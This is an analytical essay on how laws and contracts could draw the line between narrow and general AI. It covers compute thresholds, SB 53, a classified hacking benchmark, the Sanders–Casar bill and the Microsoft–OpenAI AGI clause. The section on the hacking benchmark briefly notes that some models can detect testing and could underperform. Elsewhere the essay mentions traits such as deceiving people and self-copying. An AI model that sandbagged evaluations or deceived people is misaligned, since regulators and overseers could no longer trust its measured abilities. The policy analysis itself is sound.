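The first of the ten characteristics is the lack of an agreed definition. Doker complains that policymakers confuse AGI with advanced narrow AI, but she also says that AGI has no definitive formulation. These claims are compatible, because people can recognise clear cases of something they can't define. But an official applying a separate AGI law would also have to deal with unclear cases.

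A more serious difficulty is that narrow AI can also pose wicked problems. COMPAS, a formula used by American courts, only predicted reoffending. Critics objected that it wrongly labelled black defendants as dangerous more often than white ones, while its makers replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Researchers then proved that when the groups' actual rates of reoffending differ, no formula that predicts imperfectly can satisfy both ideas of fairness. People still disagree about which one matters, so the problem has no agreed formulation and no final solution.

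Some dangerous systems pose comparatively tame problems. Almost everyone wants to stop the hacking agent from breaking into hospitals, and can tell whether they have succeeded. The adviser that answers questions on every subject poses a wicked problem if schools use it, but a fairly tame one if it explains how to make nerve gas. Wickedness depends on how much people disagree about their aims, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is or how closely it matches human abilities.

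Doker's proposal that lawmakers keep revising the rules also conflicts with her claim that each attempt at a wicked problem is irreversible. Her case for flexible rules is good for most AI, but it is weakest for the most serious dangers, where the rules might have to work the first time.

### Sharp rules on smooth quantities

Even if human-level AI does not differ in kind from other AI, legislators can still draw a line, as they routinely do for things that change gradually. People develop political judgement gradually, but election officials use a fixed voting age because they can check it against a register. To test judgement directly, they would have to examine every citizen individually and might do so unfairly.

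The legal scholar Adam Kolber analysed such rules in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and applied the idea to punishment in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). A law is smooth if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, as turning a dimmer gradually brightens a room. It is bumpy if gradual changes sometimes make no difference and sometimes make a dramatic one, as with an ordinary light switch. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A dealer 1,001 feet away gets no extra time, while dealers at 100 and 900 feet face the same increase.

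A speeding fine can be bumpy or smooth. If the limit is 60 miles an hour, a flat fine of $100 is bumpy, because a driver pays nothing at 60 and the same amount at 61 as at 90. A fine of $10 for each mile an hour over the limit is smooth, and the driver pays $10 at 61 and $300 at 90. Kolber calls the injustice of a bumpy law "rounding error". He thinks it is sometimes worth accepting because sharp cut-offs are cheap to administer, limit officials' discretion and give people fair warning.

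A vaguely worded law can still have all-or-nothing consequences. If a statute forbids "driving at an unsafe speed" and sets a flat fine, a driver pays either nothing or the whole amount, and can't be sure which. A law that required a licence for "dangerously general" AI would have the same fault. Two almost identical models could receive opposite treatment, and a developer would have good reason to argue that its model was just below the threshold, or to make sure that it was.

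Legislators could limit the effect of small measuring mistakes by grading the duties, so that more capable models might need more testing, more insurance and more outside inspectors. Some decisions are harder to grade. An authority either lets a company start a model or doesn't, though it can limit the number of users or keep the model off the internet. Grading also doesn't help if the law measures the wrong thing. For example, if duties rise with the number of tasks a system can do, the hacking agent will have hardly any duties.

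The people who apply a line also need to know its purpose. Kolber complains that American jurors have to choose between murder and manslaughter without knowing the sentence for either. A panel of scientists would be in much the same position if a law required them only to decide whether a model was AGI. They could give a more useful answer if they knew that a "yes" would require the developer to get permission before connecting the model to the internet.

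### When one mistake could be final

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, the blogger TsviBT (2024) claims to know roughly nothing about policy but doubts that the difficulty of defining AGI research would defeat a ban on it. Courts already judge things nobody can observe directly. For instance, whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed. A ban might also work even with loopholes, because most researchers want to publish their work and have society's approval.

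Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) that fuzzy definitions are tolerable in ordinary law because society survives the errors. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilisation continues, whereas a mistake about AGI might leave nobody to correct it.

She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness. She thinks an AGI ban would probably resemble product safety law and, unlike the law against murder, rely on fines rather than prison. Large companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Multinationals already arrange their taxes right up to the legal limit. By her rough guess, they get away with 80% of what the law meant to prevent, and an AGI ban that was "80% avoided" would be useless.

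The main problem with defining AGI as whatever could cause human extinction is that nobody could prove in court that a particular model was capable of it, and a developer couldn't tell beforehand whether its model was. Hernandez particularly objects to this definition because she thinks a rule based on it could take effect only after the damage. But a law can forbid creating a danger before any harm occurs, as laws on reckless driving do.

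Her alternative comes from nuclear arms control, where officials use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. She suggests similar thresholds for abilities that come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. A company whose system crossed a threshold would be liable regardless of the company's intent.

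The nuclear comparison supports her less than she thinks. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg figure to plan inspections, not as a legal limit on plutonium. It is the approximate amount from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons may not build one from any amount, and the treaty doesn't define "nuclear weapon". Arms control therefore combines a broad ban, like the one TsviBT wants, with precise figures like those Hernandez wants.

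Readers of her post raised other doubts about precision. One pointed to the American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features but left equally powerful hunting rifles on sale. Another, who works in Tokyo, said that Japan's tax authority draws deliberately ambiguous lines, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions, and punishes companies that break the spirit of the law. Hernandez replied that companies might move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. That is a serious problem, but it would arise with a precise national law too.

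A precise threshold is harder to evade and easier to enforce than a vague one, but precision can't make up for setting the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose that blocking a harmless model does society 1 unit of harm and allowing a catastrophic one does 10,000. Officials should then block any model with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic. An exact threshold that lets through models with a one in 100 chance is worse than a vague one that cautious officials apply strictly.

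For plutonium, physics helps show where to draw the line. Above a certain mass, which depends on shape and density, each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, and the reaction grows. Scientists can estimate that critical mass safely by experimenting with smaller amounts. As another reader objected, nobody knows the equivalent for AGI, and an experiment to find it could cause the disaster.

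The same reader suggested allowing only systems that are verifiably incapable of being AGI, such as a model trained only on protein structures. Someone objected that, by this logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon. But safe things are often easy to identify, and another reply pointed out that nothing built to a 1925 design is a nuclear weapon. The rule needs only a point that is certainly on the narrow side, not a border between narrow and human-level AI. It would also ban the general assistants that millions of people already use, unless officials approved them one by one.

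## Lines between narrow and general AI in laws and contracts

The EU, California, the White House and two large companies have each decided when a special rule for advanced AI applies. Their tests are very different, and a model can meet one but not another.

Schuett's (2019) criteria for legal definitions are a good way to compare these lines. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* traces most of the criteria to higher law. EU law must be proportionate, so a definition shouldn't cover systems that need no regulation, and it should be effective, so it shouldn't miss the ones that do. A definition must also be precise and understandable, under the principle of legal certainty in Europe and the vagueness doctrine in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that people of ordinary intelligence must not have to guess at a law's meaning. The last two criteria, practicability and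 flexibility, are good practice rather than legal requirements. Officials should be able to apply a definition with little effort, and legislators shouldn't have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes.

Schuett thinks the term "artificial intelligence" fails the most important of these tests. Many definitions cover harmless game-playing programs, and some leave out a self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians, because they don't count a system that fails at its task as intelligent. He would instead define the sources of risk: how engineers built a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. A rule can combine these, for example by covering only facial recognition systems built with a particular technique and used by police.

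Definitions based on technique or use are little help with AGI, because nobody knows which technique will produce it and a general system has no particular use. That leaves definitions based on capability. Schuett doubts that anyone can define general intelligence precisely enough for a statute, so he suggests regulating abilities that could lead to it. His example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

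Even that definition is hard to word. It covers AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, because the program repeatedly improved its own performance. It may not cover an AI that designs a better successor, which is the process that worries people, because the successor is arguably a different system. His general advice, to name the dangerous ability and leave "AGI" out of the statute, is better than his example.

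Most of Schuett's criteria concern whether a line is clear, whether it separates more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, and whether people can apply it beforehand. He says little about evasion, but how hard a line is to evade also matters.

### Counting a model's arithmetic

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is competent at many distinct tasks, but doesn't say how many, and the European Commission decided that it couldn't list them. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicative test, under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

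For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program corrects the model.

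The Commission justified the threshold with eight unnamed models of very roughly a billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters and exceeds the threshold, at about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many. That doesn't mean it can do more, and the Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability.

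Compute alone could not separate narrow systems from general ones. The guidelines describe a weather model and a chess program that each took 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. Both fail the other half of the test because neither produces language, or images or video from text.

A program that transcribes speech meets both parts of the test if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it also generates text. The Commission still treats it as narrow, because it exempts models that can do only a few tasks. The exemption also covers a model that only makes music, even if it sings lyrics and so technically generates speech. Conversely, an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations would count as general-purpose.

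When the clear test and the vague one disagree, the vague one therefore decides. This is tolerable because most developers can classify their models with a simple calculation, and only unusual cases require an argument about what counts as a wide range of tasks.

### The higher thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's published FAQ still gave this figure in April 2026.

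This line is unusually easy to apply before a large training run, because the developer has to reserve chips long in advance and can estimate the total computation then. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the line, even if training has not finished. Estimates may be off by 30%, which matters little when models differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

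The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can't cite its safeguards as grounds, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

A comparison with the best models shifts as those models improve. In 2029, a company could release a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra and argue that it belongs in the lower tier because it is far behind the leaders, even though it would be as good at breaking into networks as Astra was in 2026. Defenders may have better tools by then, but the comparison doesn't measure that.

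California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Foundation models are trained on broad data and designed for many uses, so a weather model would not be covered at any size. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million before the bill passed, and they dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a large developer. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but changing either threshold takes a new statute, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without one.

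### What the count leaves out

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of danger as training becomes more efficient. If researchers could produce the same ability with a third as much computation each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take fewer than 4 × 10^24 in 2028, below both California's threshold and the higher of the EU's two. Officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that ability, but raise it to cover only the leading models. The thresholds in American export controls on "high-performance computers" only had to be raised, and they still needed six updates in a decade.

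Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, but any threshold based on training compute would treat the model the same whichever harness it used.

Developers can evade the counting rules through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The Commission doesn't require them to count the larger model's training, though they must count the operations used to generate any private training data. A company could train a model with 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled version that took 5 × 10^24. The Commission can still decide to place the distilled model in the higher tier, but it would first have to notice how capable the model was.

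The rules also leave a gap for modified models. A company that adapts somebody else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork. But removing the safeguards from a freely downloadable model can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the change that does most to make the model dangerous may add no duties.

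These faults make compute a poor measure of danger, but it is still a useful first filter. It is easy to check and hard to hide from anyone who can inspect the data centre. It is also the only line based on a model's properties that officials can apply before the model exists.

### A classified test of hacking

Under the US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency takes the more direct approach of measuring a dangerous ability. It uses a classified hacking benchmark to select models for its voluntary review.

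This line identifies systems with dangerous hacking abilities better than any count of operations could. An agent that could break into networks but do nothing else would qualify, while a weather model of any size would not. But the line covers no other danger, so a model that was expert in pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Keeping the test tasks secret makes it hard to inflate a model's score, since developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. Lowering a score is easier. A developer who wanted to avoid selection could submit the model with a weak harness, and some models can detect that they are being tested and could underperform. The agency would have to try hard to get the best performance out of each model, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

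The order can be this opaque because taking part is voluntary. If Congress made the review compulsory and attached penalties, a secret pass mark would violate the principle that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Congress could solve most of this problem by publishing the standard and keeping only the tasks secret, just as driving examiners publish the skills a learner needs but not the test route.

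The test also comes late, because nobody can measure a model before it exists. The line can therefore govern a model's release or its first use inside the company, but not the decision to train it.

### Matching people or surpassing them

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would draw the line at human ability. OpenAI released Astra the same day, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It has not become law and has little chance in the present Congress.

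The sponsors have described the line in two ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both reported the higher bar.

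A system that only equalled the median adult at everything would be lawful if the bill banned just AI that surpasses people. If the bill also covered AI that matches people, the system's developer could face up to 20 years in prison, and the ban on superintelligence would include human-level AI.

The summary extends the ban to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach this level. Without this extension, a developer could avoid the ban by shipping a model with a poor harness and letting customers add a good one. But the extension would also require developers to predict what every outsider might add.

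Neither version specifies which people the system has to match, on which tasks or how reliably. This vagueness matters more when a prosecutor has to prove that a particular model meets the definition than when a committee has to write a report. A 2025 defence bill also defined AGI as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and distinguished it from narrow AI, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. But that bill would only have set up a committee to report on the subject.

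A separate clause in Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not they match people at anything else. This definition addresses the danger directly, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it.

The public statement on superintelligence that many researchers signed in October 2025 set a much higher threshold, describing superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) on pausing the construction of AI data centres quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe.

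No system in use in 2026 comes close to meeting that description at every cognitive task, so a ban on those terms would not affect existing products. But a system could automate AI research long before it outperformed everyone at everything, so the process the signatories fear might be well advanced by the time the ban applied. To be useful, a ban with such a high threshold also needs a lower one that gives earlier warning.

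### Precursor traits

The Sanders–Casar bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of" AI research and development. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six.

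This is close to what Schuett recommended, and most of the traits indicate danger far better than general human parity does. But the bill sets no measurable threshold for them. In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in the magazine Reason that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems. His best evidence is the sponsors' claim in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

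He is probably right about hacking. OpenAI's safety policy puts Astra at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. His argument about research is less certain, because a court could read "automate the process" to mean the whole process, which AI at Anthropic could not yet carry out when METR investigated. American courts also tend to resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

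"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply, since reasonable analyses of METR's evidence give estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic ranging from almost nothing to nearly threefold. If Congress replaced "greatly" with "by a factor of two", a criminal conviction might depend on which statistical method the jury preferred. Such an uncertain estimate would work better as a trigger for reports to the government, where a mistake would mean only some extra paperwork.

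Read literally, the trait of deceiving people would cover poker programs, because they bluff, and the bill would make it a crime to own one. One such program, Pluribus, beat leading professionals in 2019. A court might well conclude that bluffing at cards could never lead to superintelligence, but a developer shouldn't have to wait for a ruling to know whether a poker program is legal.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering recklessness seems right for a ban on creating a danger, since a developer who ignored clear signs that a training run would produce a banned ability should not escape punishment by saying it didn't mean to. But it makes the undefined traits more worrying, because people can be reckless only about a risk they can recognise.

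Other proposals now focus on a single ability. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced legislation that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority for the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A definition will need to cover an AI that builds its successor but not every program that helps an engineer.

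### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to find a workable definition of AGI, but they eventually stopped trying. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. The restriction was meant to stop one investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI had promised to develop for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter, which depends on "most economically valuable work".

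The clause became a bigger problem as Microsoft's investment grew, because its definition was vague and OpenAI's board would apply it in a dispute worth billions to Microsoft. The reported test of $100 billion in profit would have been clearer, but profit does not measure ability.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant.

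The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, compute thresholds would apply to its models. The companies chose a measurable quantity for this restriction, which engineers had to follow from day to day.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI trigger in their contract with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whatever OpenAI's models can do by then. Greg Brockman therefore did not affect the contract when he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" four months later. A formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have started a dispute over a large part of OpenAI's income.

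A fixed date is clear and nobody can game it, but it doesn't depend on what AI systems can do. That suits a contract, which only has to divide money in a way both sides accept. A safety law that took effect on a fixed date might come years too early or too late. The history of the clause is good evidence that "AGI" is a bad trigger when the parties have opposing interests, but it doesn't show that every threshold based on ability would fail.

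It also shows that developers' incentives depend on what happens when they cross the line. Under the original contract, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a prosecutor could read Brockman's remark to a jury, so companies would stop making such remarks. If a regulator relied on developers to announce when they had crossed the line, they would give whichever answer benefited them more.

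### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should single out the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, which would avoid having to define a dangerous model. One possible trigger is spending on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year.

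Accountants can check such a figure, and it applies before a company trains any particular model. It also removes some of the difficulties with internal use. If a company retrains a model a little every day, nobody has to decide when it has become a new one, because the company always has the same duties to assess risks, protect the model from theft and report accidents. Bank regulators similarly supervise a bank's overall risk management as well as individual transactions.

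Spending is a better trigger for legal duties than revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. California's $500 million revenue test would exempt a company like that from the law's heaviest duties, however advanced its models became.

Spending is still only a rough measure of danger. A carmaker could spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software and nothing on general models, so the law would have to describe which research counts, which brings back part of the definition problem. A small group that stole a powerful model, or removed the safeguards from a free one, would spend almost nothing. A company might also divide its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less, though legislators can counter that by adding the budgets together.

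The proposal works best against dangers that arise inside a leading laboratory, such as theft, loss of control and faster AI research. Rules about use cover these dangers worst. The proposal would need other rules alongside it, because most harm from AI involves customers whom no developer supervises.

### Four systems, nine tests

The first three systems in this table come from the Commission's examples. The weather model and the speech transcriber each took 10^24 operations to train. The small language model took 10^22 and can't do a wide range of tasks competently. "Unsettled" means that public information doesn't determine the answer.

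| Test | Weather model | Speech transcriber | Small language model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | No | No, by exception | No | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | No | No | No | Almost certainly, by ability; compute unsettled |
| California: 10^26 operations | No | No | No | Unsettled |
| June 2026 order: hacking benchmark | No | No | Almost certainly not | Probably; score classified |
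| Sanders–Casar summary: matches or exceeds people | No | No | No | Unsettled |
| Sanders–Casar bill: any precursor trait | No | No | Unsettled | Very probably |
| 2025 statement: outperforms everyone | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI clause, October 2025 terms | No | No | No | Unsettled; no panel ruled |
| Developer's spending | Depends on developer | Depends on developer | Depends on developer | Yes |

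OpenAI doesn't usually publish its models' training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra crossed California's line, but OpenAI knows and regulators could require it to tell them. Even if OpenAI handed over all its records, that wouldn't settle how Astra compares with people, because Brockman and his critics disagree about which people and which tasks should count.

It is unclear whether the precursor test covers the small language model, because even a weak chatbot can tell a convincing lie. If that counts as a capacity to deceive people, the bill covers a model that the EU considers too limited to be general-purpose.

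The developer test gives the oddest results for narrow systems. Google makes weather models and spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so the test would cover it but not a university with an identical weather model. This difference is harmless if the duties concern how the company handles its most powerful systems, but it would make little sense if they required a safety case for each weather model.

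A line between narrow and general AI needs to be more precise when misclassification has worse consequences. If the Commission misclassified the speech transcriber, the developer would have to write some documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and could contest the decision. Those burdens are light enough for the EU to rely on a rough number and a vague exception. A legislator who wants to attach a 20-year prison sentence to the line needs a far more precise one, and human parity is the hardest of these tests to make precise.
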